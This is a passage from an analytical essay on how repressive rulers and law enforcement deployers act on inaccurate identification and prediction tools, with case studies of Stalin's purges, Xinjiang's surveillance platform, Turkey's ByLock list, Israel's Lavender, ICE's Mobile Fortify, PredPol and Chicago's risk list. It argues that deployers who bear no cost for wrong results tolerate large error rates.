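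The model also leaves out the officials who carried out the orders. Regional police chiefs competed to exceed their quotas, partly because leniency could get them arrested. Each interrogation produced more names, and an office that didn't pursue them risked a charge of conspiracy. These pressures could explain much of the overshoot in 1937 even if Stalin never considered how accurate the labels were. But Stalin personally approved many quota increases and ended the mass operations with a single decree in November 1938, so he could presumably have stopped them earlier.

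### Costs, anger and the number of enemies

In the model, each elimination costs the ruler the same amount, regardless of who the victim is or how many came before. In practice, costs varied. By May 1930 the Soviet regime had deported only about 99,500 of the 154,000 kulak families it had planned to deport, mainly because transport and new settlements were expensive. It filled its quota for camps and executions without this difficulty.

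Some of the harm to the ruler also comes later. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) studies the 1,864 Soviet officers who received general-grade ranks when the army reintroduced them in 1935. At least 780 of them had been executed by the end of 1939. Among officers of the same rank, the younger ones, whom Zakharov and Sonin take to be more able, were more likely to be victims. After Germany invaded in 1941, the army tended to promote younger officers. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that the purge contributed to the army's defeats in the first year of the war, although they grant that the evidence is correlational. If a ruler foresees harm like this, or if each further victim harms him more than the last, poor information will deter him sooner than the model predicts.

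A second assumption is that killing innocent people makes nobody angry. Suppose instead that each wrongful killing in the example above turns just one surviving relative into an enemy. At 95% accuracy, enemies would make up about 7.8% of the survivors, still below the 10% the ruler started with. At 80% accuracy they would make up about 22%, and he would have been safer doing nothing. Gregory and colleagues leave open whether terror creates enemies or deters them. They note that Stalin kept his campaigns as secret as he could, with arrests at night and families told that executed relatives were in prison. They read this as a sign that he feared making more enemies.

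The third assumption, that the ruler knows how many enemies he has, is perhaps the least realistic. Fear makes people hide their opinions, so a repressive ruler may know less about his enemies than a mild one. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) analyses a regime so repressive that neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. The ruler can mobilise his security forces when there may be no threat, or hold back and risk leaving a real one unanswered.

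Overestimating the threat leads a ruler to kill more people. Suppose he believes that 10% of his million subjects are enemies when the true share is 5%, which is already the safe level. With labels that are 80% accurate, he will kill about 194,000 people, some 160,000 of whom are not enemies, although under the model nobody needed to die.

A ruler can also base his estimate of α on fear, so that no evidence could lower it. In *Stalin on Deficiencies in Party Work* (1937), a speech to the party's Central Committee, Stalin accused party organisations of complacency about spies and wreckers. According to a historian's note introducing the speech, its logic was that if officials saw no conspiracy, this proved only that they had not been vigilant enough.

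### When better information leads to repression

So far the ruler has already decided to repress. In the full model he first chooses between repression and an election that he might lose, and here better information works in the opposite direction. Repression costs him a fixed amount per victim. More accurate labels mean fewer victims, so they make repression cheaper and therefore more attractive. (The working paper's appendix muddles the signs in its proof, but the result follows directly from the cost.)

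Suppose the ruler in the example would rather risk an election than eliminate more than 100,000 people. At 80% accuracy he would need to eliminate 194,000, so he holds the election and eliminates nobody. At 95% accuracy he needs to eliminate only 79,500, so he chooses repression, and those people lose their lives or their freedom, including 25,600 who were not enemies. The worst case is an accuracy of about 92%, where the labels are just good enough for him to choose repression. He then eliminates about 100,000 people, roughly 45,000 of whom are not enemies, and any further improvement in accuracy reduces the number of victims.

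This supports the argument from unreliability, since a high error rate can deter a ruler who suffers the consequences. But he must also have an alternative to repression that he would accept. Russia's Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the votes in the election of 1917, and Lenin shut down the resulting assembly after one day. Stalin never seriously considered free elections. Poor information does not stop a ruler like that from using repression, and affects only how many people he kills.

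Better information about opponents may also lead a regime to increase indiscriminate repression, which does not use that information. In *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, on the JOP blog, the political scientist Jessica Sun summarises a model in which a regime can punish visible opponents, repress people regardless of their views, or do both. Punishing opponents makes opposition more dangerous. Indiscriminate repression can free up property and contracts for other people, who then have more reason to keep working than to join a revolt. Under some conditions, each kind of repression makes the other more useful, so a regime that finds it cheaper to identify opponents may increase both. Sun finds the danger greatest when such a regime also lacks the money to buy support.

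### Punishing groups

A ruler who cannot identify individual enemies may label people by ethnicity, religion or home region instead. In the example, suppose that 35% of a minority of 200,000 people are enemies, compared with 3.75% of everyone else, so that the overall share is still 10%. Minority membership then has a precision of 35%, slightly better than the 31% of individual labels at 80% accuracy. A ruler who went by group alone would eliminate about 167,000 people, fewer than the 194,000 he would need to eliminate using those individual labels. But all the victims would come from the minority, which would lose five-sixths of its members, and about 108,000 of the victims would not be enemies.

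Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows a similar pattern, though the regime more often punished people than eliminated them. Blaydes (2018), in *State of Repression*, used captured government documents to find out what the regime knew about its citizens. It often knew little, and it knew less about some communities than others, particularly those in the three Kurdish provinces of the north. When people there rebelled and the regime could not tell who was responsible, it punished whole communities. A review of the book adds that the regime could closely monitor communities nearer to its own supporters in language or geography, and could pick out individuals there.

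*A Theory of Demographically Targeted Repression* (Rozenas 2020) raises a problem with this explanation. A threat deters people best when punishment depends on what they do. If members of a group face arrest however they behave, they gain little from being loyal, and some who would have supported the regime may oppose it in the hope that it falls before it arrests them. In Rozenas's model, a regime that knows only which group people belong to and has imprecise information about their actions still does better not to single out a group, even one known to be inclined to rebel. Singling out a group can benefit the regime only when the regime is more likely to fall if several groups oppose it together, because unequal treatment can keep them from joining forces.

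Poor information alone therefore does not explain group punishment meant to deter. It comes closer to explaining punishment meant to remove enemies, as in the model of Gregory and colleagues, where nobody changes sides and so each enemy killed reduces the total, whatever the survivors conclude. Iraq's regime wanted obedience from the people it punished, and Blaydes finds that collective punishment there hardened the divisions between communities.

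Rulers sometimes rely on group labels even when they have files on individuals. Zakharov and Sonin find that among the Red Army's generals, ethnic Russians were less likely to be purged than others, and Latvians were hit especially hard. The secret police had departments attached to army units, with their own networks of informants, so the state already had the means to learn more about these men.

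## Users who do not pay for wrong results

The ruler in Gregory and colleagues' model has at least one reason to want fewer errors, because every unnecessary killing leaves him worse off. Many deployers have no such reason.

### When acting on a poor result pays

A deployer is indifferent to error if learning that many outputs are wrong does not change its decision to act on them. Telling the deployer the error rate tests for this. An indifferent deployer will carry on, while one that didn't know will stop, add checks or raise the threshold, as South Wales Police did after the Champions League final.

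A malicious deployer also carries on despite wrong results, but because it wants to hurt the people on the list. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine offering a corrected list that takes no extra money or effort to use. An indifferent deployer has no reason to refuse it, whereas an official who wants a particular man in prison will not remove his name.

The saboteur's calculation from earlier also applies to a deployer, with the precision *P* of the flags in place of the chance of success. If the deployer gains *V* from acting on a correct flag and loses *K* from acting on a wrong one, acting on flags benefits the deployer on average when *PV* > (1 − *P*)*K*, or *P* > *K*/(*V* + *K*).

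| Deployer's loss from a wrong result, relative to its gain from a correct one | Lowest precision at which acting pays |
|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 1% |
| A thousandth | 0.1% |

The harm to the wrongly flagged person does not appear in the rule. It matters only if something turns it into a cost for the deployer, such as a lawsuit, a reprimand or a lost election. When nothing does, *K* is close to zero and almost any precision is good enough. Even the tool that flags 10,000 bystanders to find ten targets is worth acting on if a wrong result costs the deployer less than about a thousandth of what a correct one brings. (Cells and officers' time are limited, so the deployer may not get through the whole list, but that is no help to the bystanders it does reach.)

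Several things can bring *K* close to zero. If superiors count all arrests, a wrong one earns the same credit as a right one, and *K* can even become negative. Legal immunity also lowers *K*. In 2022, for example, the US Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent for damages over alleged excessive force. People can still bring some claims against the government, but then taxpayers pay instead of the agent. Where there is no appeal, the office that made a mistake may never hear of it, so nobody there learns the error rate. And if the victims are foreigners, prisoners or a despised minority, politicians lose few votes by ignoring them.

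Outsiders can rarely see *K*, but they can often see which checks a deployer skips. A check that costs *c* and would catch every wrong flag is worth making if (1 − *P*)*K* is greater than *c*. A deployer that skips such a check when *c* is small either believes that *P* is close to 1 or has a very small *K*. In the first case it trusts the tool, mistakenly if the tool is often wrong, and in the second it is indifferent to errors. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until someone shows the deployer the errors.

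### Mobile Fortify

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to a matching service that CBP also uses for travellers. If nothing matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for those, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. ICE doesn't let people decline to be photographed, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even if they match nobody.

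When the app finds a match, it shows the agent the person's biographical details and whether they have been ordered to leave the country (Cox, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). The databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a scan searches even a modest part of that collection, a stranger has far more chances to resemble someone in it than someone on any British police watchlist.

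The most serious allegation comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In a late 2025 statement reported by Common Dreams, he said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, has not released a policy on the app that would confirm or contradict it.

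The department's public inventory of AI systems, as reproduced by the DHS AI Explorer, describes the app's output more modestly, as "possible matches". In a letter to the department, the privacy group EPIC (2025) and two dozen other organisations pointed out that CBP, which developed Mobile Fortify, looks at identity documents when there is a problem with a match, as do airport security staff, so CBP does not treat a match as final either. A 2023 departmental directive barred officials from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and the signatories asked whether it was still in force. If Thompson is right, two agencies in one department respond to the same kind of mistake in opposite ways, so the difference must come from the deployer rather than the technology.

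404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, based on a CBP official's testimony, that agents in Oregon scanned the face of a woman they had already detained and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The woman appears to be the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over arrests without warrants. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* quotes an officer's testimony in that case that the first search had found a "similar person" and that he "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The judge noted that nothing short of fingerprints would have given certainty.

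The wrong names did not cause her arrest, which came first, but they did not lead ICE to release her either. ICE took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, that same day and released her only after her lawyers had gone to court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

An agent in Oregon also testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Stephen Miller, a White House adviser, has given the national target as 3,000 a day. Agents in Oregon used a second app, Elite, to choose where to go. It marks people on a map if they have an "immigration nexus", which could include someone who immigrated lawfully and became a citizen. A witness described Elite's leads as generally "not accurate", but the agents used them anyway. Poor leads are still more useful than none to a team that has to make eight arrests a day.

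Asked about face recognition in October 2025, the department would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In May 2026 a senior immigration official told a border security conference that wrongful arrests of citizens had "happened zero times". That same week, agents detained Leonardo Garcia Venegas, a US citizen, for the third time, although he had shown them a REAL ID, a federally recognised identity card (Foy, 2026, *Why Have Immigration Agents Detained This American Citizen Three Times?*). The app was not the deciding factor in his case, but the department will not learn how often it makes mistakes if it counts none.

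Opponents have tried the courts and Congress. Illinois sued in January 2026, and its complaint includes an encounter with a man who had said he was an American citizen, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Thompson and Adriano Espaillat introduced a bill to restrict the app the same month. In February the Oregon judge ordered ICE to stop arresting people there without a warrant unless the agent first has good reason to think the person would escape before the agent could get one. The order does not restrict the app. The government appealed in April.

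A lawsuit in Maine alleges that the department used Mobile Fortify and other surveillance to intimidate people who film arrests. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, October 2026) uses court records from that case to show how ICE's files on people can feed CBP's screening at the border. A mistaken entry in those files could presumably affect how someone is screened at an airport.

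The number of users has been growing. In June 2026 Cox published an internal document on a similar app for local police who do immigration work for ICE, potentially at more than a thousand agencies. Some officers already had access by then, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), and could compare faces with more than 250 million government records. It was unclear whether anyone could challenge a wrong match. Federal agents had used Mobile Fortify throughout a large operation in Minnesota early in 2026. In late September, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) still described street scans as current practice in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*. They argue that the errors fall most heavily on black migrants, because face recognition has historically been less accurate for darker skin and agents scan black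 migrants more often.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It collects data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, flags people as suspicious, and sends their names to local officials to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report, examined the code of the phone app these officials use and found that many of the rules were simple. If someone used an unusual amount of electricity, or drove a car registered to another person, the app could prompt an official to find out why. Other grounds for suspicion included rarely using the front door, having little contact with neighbours and installing any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp.

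The flags were probably right about much of this behaviour. The mistake was to treat it as a sign of extremism. The false-positive rate must have been enormous, because nearly everyone who uses WhatsApp or has a large electricity bill is harmless. The police had no good way to measure that rate, because a person in a camp who never commits an attack looks the same whether the camp prevented an attack or the person was never going to commit one.

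The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, according to leaked police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the China Cables. Officials placed only 706 of them, about 3%, in criminal detention. They sent 15,683, or 64%, to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. Officials could send people to the camps without a court deciding whether the flag was right.

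Another bulletin dealt with Zapya, a file-sharing app with more than 1.8 million users in the region. Under it, officials had to investigate suspicious users one by one and send anyone they could not clear for training. An unresolved flag therefore counted against the person, and few people can prove that they will not become extremists. A list from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch described in 2020, gives the reasons for more than 2,000 detentions that followed flags from the platform. Officials detained one woman because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

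Officials had reason to fear correcting mistakes. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, quietly released more than 7,000 people from the camps, and the party removed and prosecuted him, according to internal papers that the *New York Times* published in 2019. Officials faced no comparable risk for leaving a harmless person in a camp. In the decision rule, *V* includes the blame an official escapes by acting, so *V* was large here and *K* was close to zero.

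China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". The government described the camps as voluntary vocational centres that had prevented terrorism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. These statements do not address how often the platform was wrong.

### ByLock

In Turkey, the authorities relied on a list of people who appeared to have used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and needed no artificial intelligence. The app was available for a time in Google's and Apple's app stores. After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whose movement it classes as a terrorist organisation, and argued that they had built ByLock for their own use. Its intelligence service obtained data from the app's server. Investigators then looked for internet connections to the server's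 addresses and traced them to individual subscribers. Turkish courts came to treat use of the app as enough to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation.

A connection to the server did not always mean that someone had used ByLock. In December 2017 the chief prosecutor in Ankara announced that 11,480 phone numbers were on the list by mistake. Their owners had installed other apps, such as a music player and one that showed the direction of prayer, which contacted ByLock's server without their knowledge. The prosecutor said Gülen's followers had set this up to hide the real users. Defence lawyers and independent computer experts had argued for months that a connection did not prove use, while people on the list lost their jobs or sat in jail. The mistaken entries equal about a tenth of the roughly 100,000 users the authorities have identified in all.

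Once the authorities acknowledged the error, they removed the names and courts began to release people. They did not reconsider whether using the app proved membership.

The European Court of Human Rights took up that question in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*. Turkish courts had sentenced Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months, mainly on evidence that he had used ByLock. In September 2023 the European court's Grand Chamber found, by eleven votes to six, that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law. Turkish law requires proof that a member knew the organisation's aims and intended to take part, and the Turkish courts had in effect presumed both from his use of the app. The Grand Chamber also found the trial unfair, partly because he had no real chance to challenge the data. It accepted that ByLock was no ordinary messaging app and that using it could suggest some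 link with Gülen's movement. With about 8,500 similar applications waiting, the court told Turkey to address the problem generally.

Turkey's justice minister replied that the European Court had exceeded its authority. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024 and convicted him again. In July 2025 the European Court found the same violations in the cases of 239 more people.

### Lavender

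In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli system called Lavender. He had interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known militants and looked for similar patterns, such as being in the same WhatsApp group or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

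The army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong. Officers had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that precision held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 had no affiliation. The number who were not fighters may have been higher, because someone can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. The officers said that Lavender sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had been given a phone that once belonged to a militant.

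After the sample check, the army approved the list for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. A second system alerted them when the man had come home, and the army often bombed the house at night with his family inside. For a junior militant, the officers said, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Bystanders therefore died even when Lavender had correctly identified a militant, and everyone in the house was a bystander when it had not.

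Commanders kept asking for more targets, and the number available depended on where the army set the threshold. One officer told Abraham that the army treated mistakes "statistically". Because of the operation's scale, nobody had to be sure about a given name as long as the system was right often enough.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the army has not released records that would settle the matter. But six officers gave broadly consistent accounts of procedures they said they had followed themselves.

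### Indifference or mistaken trust

If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender is the clearest case of indifference. Mistaken trust can't explain it, because the army had measured the errors before it dropped the checks. The missing checks are stronger evidence of indifference than the accepted error rate. A deployer that cared about wrong strikes might still accept a precision of 90%, because it would gain on average even if it lost almost nine times as much from a wrong strike as it gained from a correct one. But with one name in ten wrong, ten careful checks would on average have prevented one wrong strike, so an army that skipped them valued the people in the house it hit less than the time and delay of ten checks. The delay may have mattered in a war, since a militant can move while an analyst reads his file, but the army still chose to let strangers bear the risk.

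Xinjiang also shows indifference, in a different form. Some officials may have sincerely believed that the platform could find extremists, but the instruction to send people for training whenever suspicion remained did not depend on that belief, and neither did the punishment of an official who let people go. Malice may also explain the leadership's actions. The leadership wanted to change how Uyghurs lived, so it had little reason to regret detaining a devout man who posed no danger or to see many of the platform's false positives as mistakes.

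Turkey's treatment of the 11,480 mistaken entries looks like misplaced trust, because the authorities changed course when experts proved the error. It was a slow and costly correction, but an indifferent deployer would not have made it. The refusal to change after the Yalçınkaya judgment is harder to classify. A Turkish judge who is convinced that only Gülen's followers used ByLock can reject the European Court's reasoning in good faith. A judge who merely fears for his career would hand down the same sentence, and the judgments do not show which kind is more common. (Turkey dismissed thousands of judges after the coup attempt, so the fear would be reasonable.)

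Mobile Fortify is the hardest case to judge. The word "definitive" suggests trust, since an officer who believes the app cannot be wrong has a reason to suspect that the birth certificate is forged. The department's leaders would find that hard to believe, because their own inventory lists "possible matches" and their other agencies check documents. In Oregon, the officer knew he had no reliable match and the woman still went to Tacoma, which suggests indifference. But one arrest can't establish what thousands of agents think. Publishing an error rate for street scans would be a fair test, especially if ICE then had to decide whether its officers may keep ignoring birth certificates.

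## Lists and predictions that produce their own confirmation

A published error rate is a fair test of a tool only if someone can tell right outputs from wrong ones without relying on the tool. Fingerprints, for example, can show whether a face match was correct. But forecasts of where crime will happen or who will turn violent are usually checked against police records, and the forecasts influence which records the police create. Officers sent to one street will find offences of a kind they would have missed on a street they weren't sent to. The new records make the forecast look right, and if the software uses them as data, they also shape the next forecast.

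### Two districts with the same amount of crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model this with an urn of coloured balls. A town has one police officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district, and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. He is equally likely to find one in either district.

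Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first crime he finds happens to be in A. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so he goes to A two days in three. If the next crime is also in A, he goes there three days in four, although A has no more crime than B.

After ten recorded crimes, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so the chance that all ten come from one district is 2 in 11, or 18%. If the officer had chosen the district each morning by tossing a fair coin, the chance would be about 0.2%. In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with at least three-quarters of them.

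The urn also preserves any bias in the old records. Suppose it starts with six red balls and four black ones because the police used to patrol A more. The next recorded crime comes from A with a probability of 60%, which raises A's share to 7/11, and otherwise A's share falls to 6/11. The average is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

A's expected share stays at 60% however long the process runs. With 600 red balls and 400 black ones, the actual share will also stay close to 60%, so more data of this kind does not correct the mistake.

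Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds crime even slightly more often in B than in A, such as on 11% of visits rather than 10%, he will eventually spend all his time in B. But this can take a very long time. In this urn, the ratio of B's records to A's grows roughly as the tenth root of A's total, so going from equal records to nine to one would take about 3.5 billion times as many records in A as at the start, which is more than any police force will ever log.

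Patrols concentrate in one district much faster when old records fade, as they do in PredPol, a commercial program that uses past crimes to mark small squares on a map for patrol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with an urn in which each ball, representing a record, had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They used estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, where the correct split of patrols was 57% to 43%. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the district that should have received 57%.

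Reports from residents limit the damage, because they reach the police wherever officers are. If accurate reports carry half the weight, the model's formula gives the first Oakland district 60% of patrols instead of 57%, a small error. The loop should therefore matter most for offences that the police mostly find themselves, such as drug possession, and least for offences that residents usually report, such as burglary.

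### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records of drug crime. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas.

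For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated drug use was similar. So the algorithm reproduced a bias in its data even without feedback. To simulate feedback, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted squares then widened. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if officers found more crime where they looked harder, but not how much more they actually find.

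PredPol objected that it excluded drug crime from its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum and Isaac replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they chose drugs because health surveys provide an independent measure, and that any police data will vary with police attention and residents' willingness to report. Both points are sound. The company's choice of crimes reduces the problem, which is a reason not to apply the Oakland numbers to PredPol's actual customers.

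Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some records of the crimes officers discover. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits in both districts and spends 900 of 1,000 days in A. He will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the force keeps a random 10% of the records from A, matching B's share of his time, and a random 90% of those from B, matching A's share, about nine remain from each. Crimes reported by residents do not need this correction. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the correction brought patrols to roughly the right split, though the results were noisy.

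To use the correction, a force has to record whether officers discovered each crime or residents reported it. It also has to know how likely it was to patrol each area, and that likelihood can't be zero. If a force patrols only its 20 highest-ranked squares, its officers collect no data on the others, and reweighting can't replace the missing data. The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere and that residents report it equally often. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if those assumptions don't hold.

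### Field tests of PredPol

The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the algorithm with police analysts who picked the same number of 150-metre squares as it did. It measured accuracy with "silent" tests, in which officers did not have the predictions being scored, so patrols could not produce the confirmation. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the burglaries and car crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's and 1.0% for squares chosen at random.

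In the field trial, officers in three Los Angeles divisions received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day, without knowing which they had. At the average amount of patrol time, the algorithm's maps were associated with 7.4% less crime. The analysts' maps were associated with a 3.5% drop, which was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to establish that the algorithm did better. Once officers had the algorithm's maps, its hit rate in the Southwest division fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. The fall may be chance, but one would also expect a fall if patrols prevented some of the predicted crimes, in which case the algorithm would look less accurate the more crime it helped prevent.

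In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reanalysed the same trials and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's predictions and days when they used analysts' maps. Arrests inside the predicted squares roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so many more crimes occurred there that arrests per crime were unchanged or lower. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but their result is still good evidence that the software added no racial bias to arrests beyond what the analysts' maps produced. The comparison can't detect a bias that both shared, and it doesn't cover stops and searches. The doubling also shows why the choice of data matters, because the software used reported property crimes, and if it had used arrests, the extra arrests would have led it to predict the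 same squares again.

In a separate trial, however, prediction reduced property crime no more than ordinary patrols of known hot spots (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). R Street Institute's July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, describes place-based prediction as promising despite its mixed record.

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, but police there say they never used it to direct patrols. If so, the predictions could not have influenced the crime reports later used to test them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the right type, in the right place and during the right shift. The share was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.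 The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) reports that the software predicted 34 of 336 relevant crimes.

The Markup rates this as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is probably too harsh. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 460 boxes of the size used in the check, so a random box and shift would have matched a robbery or assault about 0.05% of the time. The software did roughly ten times better. An officer following it would still have visited about 180 boxes for every match, and any experienced officer already knows the worst blocks.

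If a force had counted a prediction as correct whenever someone reported a crime of any kind in the box during the shift, it would have seen a hit rate of 18%, more than 40 times the rate under the stricter definition. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised the software because a robbery had taken place ten feet from a predicted location.

These errors harmed hardly anyone in Plainfield, because the police ignored the predictions and then cancelled the contract. In 11 other departments, The Markup found that arrest rates in the areas the software flagged were about the same on days with and without a prediction. This is evidence that the predictions did not strongly confirm themselves in practice, at least through arrests. The company that made the software closed at the end of 2023.

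### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 Chicago's police used a model to list 426 people as the most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model's first version counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of one. District commanders received the names with almost no guidance on what to do, and most told officers to make contact with the people listed.

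Saunders and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, compared these people with others who had similar risk scores and criminal histories but were not on the list. Such people existed because some districts had fewer high scorers and officials had some discretion over names. Being on the list did not significantly change a person's chance of being shot or killed over the next year. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

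Listed people were 39% more likely to have recorded contact with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second figure is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and its margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. Saunders and colleagues found little sign that the extra contact caused the extra arrests. The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

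If detectives consulted the list when looking for suspects, arrests can't show whether it was accurate, because listed people would make up a larger share of those arrested even if they committed no more shootings than before. The police later said that 80% of people arrested over shootings in 2016 were on the list, but nobody had independently verified this figure, according to RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016). Some of the extra arrests of listed people may well have been correct, and Saunders and colleagues think the list may have helped to solve shootings. The police also said that three-quarters of shooting victims were on the list. If true, this is better evidence, because detectives' use of the list doesn't affect who is counted as a victim. The model did improve, and its developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence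 within 18 months.

A visit from the police can also change what happens to someone. Robert McDaniel, whom Lum and Isaac describe, was 22 and had no record of violence when a police commander came to his home in 2013 to warn him. McDaniel told *The Verge* in 2021 that neighbours thought the police attention meant he was an informant, and that he had since been shot twice. If he is right about the motive, the list helped to cause the shootings that it correctly predicted.

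By July 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, because the model now covered everyone arrested in the previous four years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the model counted arrests even if prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person. An unfounded arrest could therefore raise a score, and a raised score could bring more police attention. This loop was interrupted between August 2016 and January 2019 because the department did not update the scores, so new arrests had no effect on them. People who had stayed out of trouble also kept their old scores.

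Officers also assumed a score meant more than it did. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. The department had identified 16.3% as gang members in its own data. It ended the programme in November 2019.

### Why wrong names stay on a list

The United States' main terrorism watchlist shows how errors can last even without a predictive model. It grew from about 120,000 names when it began in December 2003 to about two million by the end of 2023, according to CBS News (2023). Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, counted more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. Outsiders cannot reconcile the two totals.

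An agency needs only "reasonable suspicion" to add someone to the US terrorist watchlist, far less than a criminal conviction requires. In 2013 agencies made 468,749 nominations, and the centre that runs the list rejected about 1% of them, according to a government court filing. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 105 records that had already been through a quality check and found errors or inconsistencies in 38%. A second audit, in 2009, found that the FBI had been late to remove people in 72% of the closed cases sampled and had failed to nominate suspects in 15% of the terrorism investigations sampled.

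Officials have more reason to keep a name on a watchlist than to remove it. An official who removes someone takes the blame if that person later attacks, and gains almost nothing if the person doesn't. Keeping an innocent person on the list for ten years causes no comparable scandal. After a Nigerian man whom the US government had failed to watchlist tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, officials made it easier to list people on the word of a single credible source.

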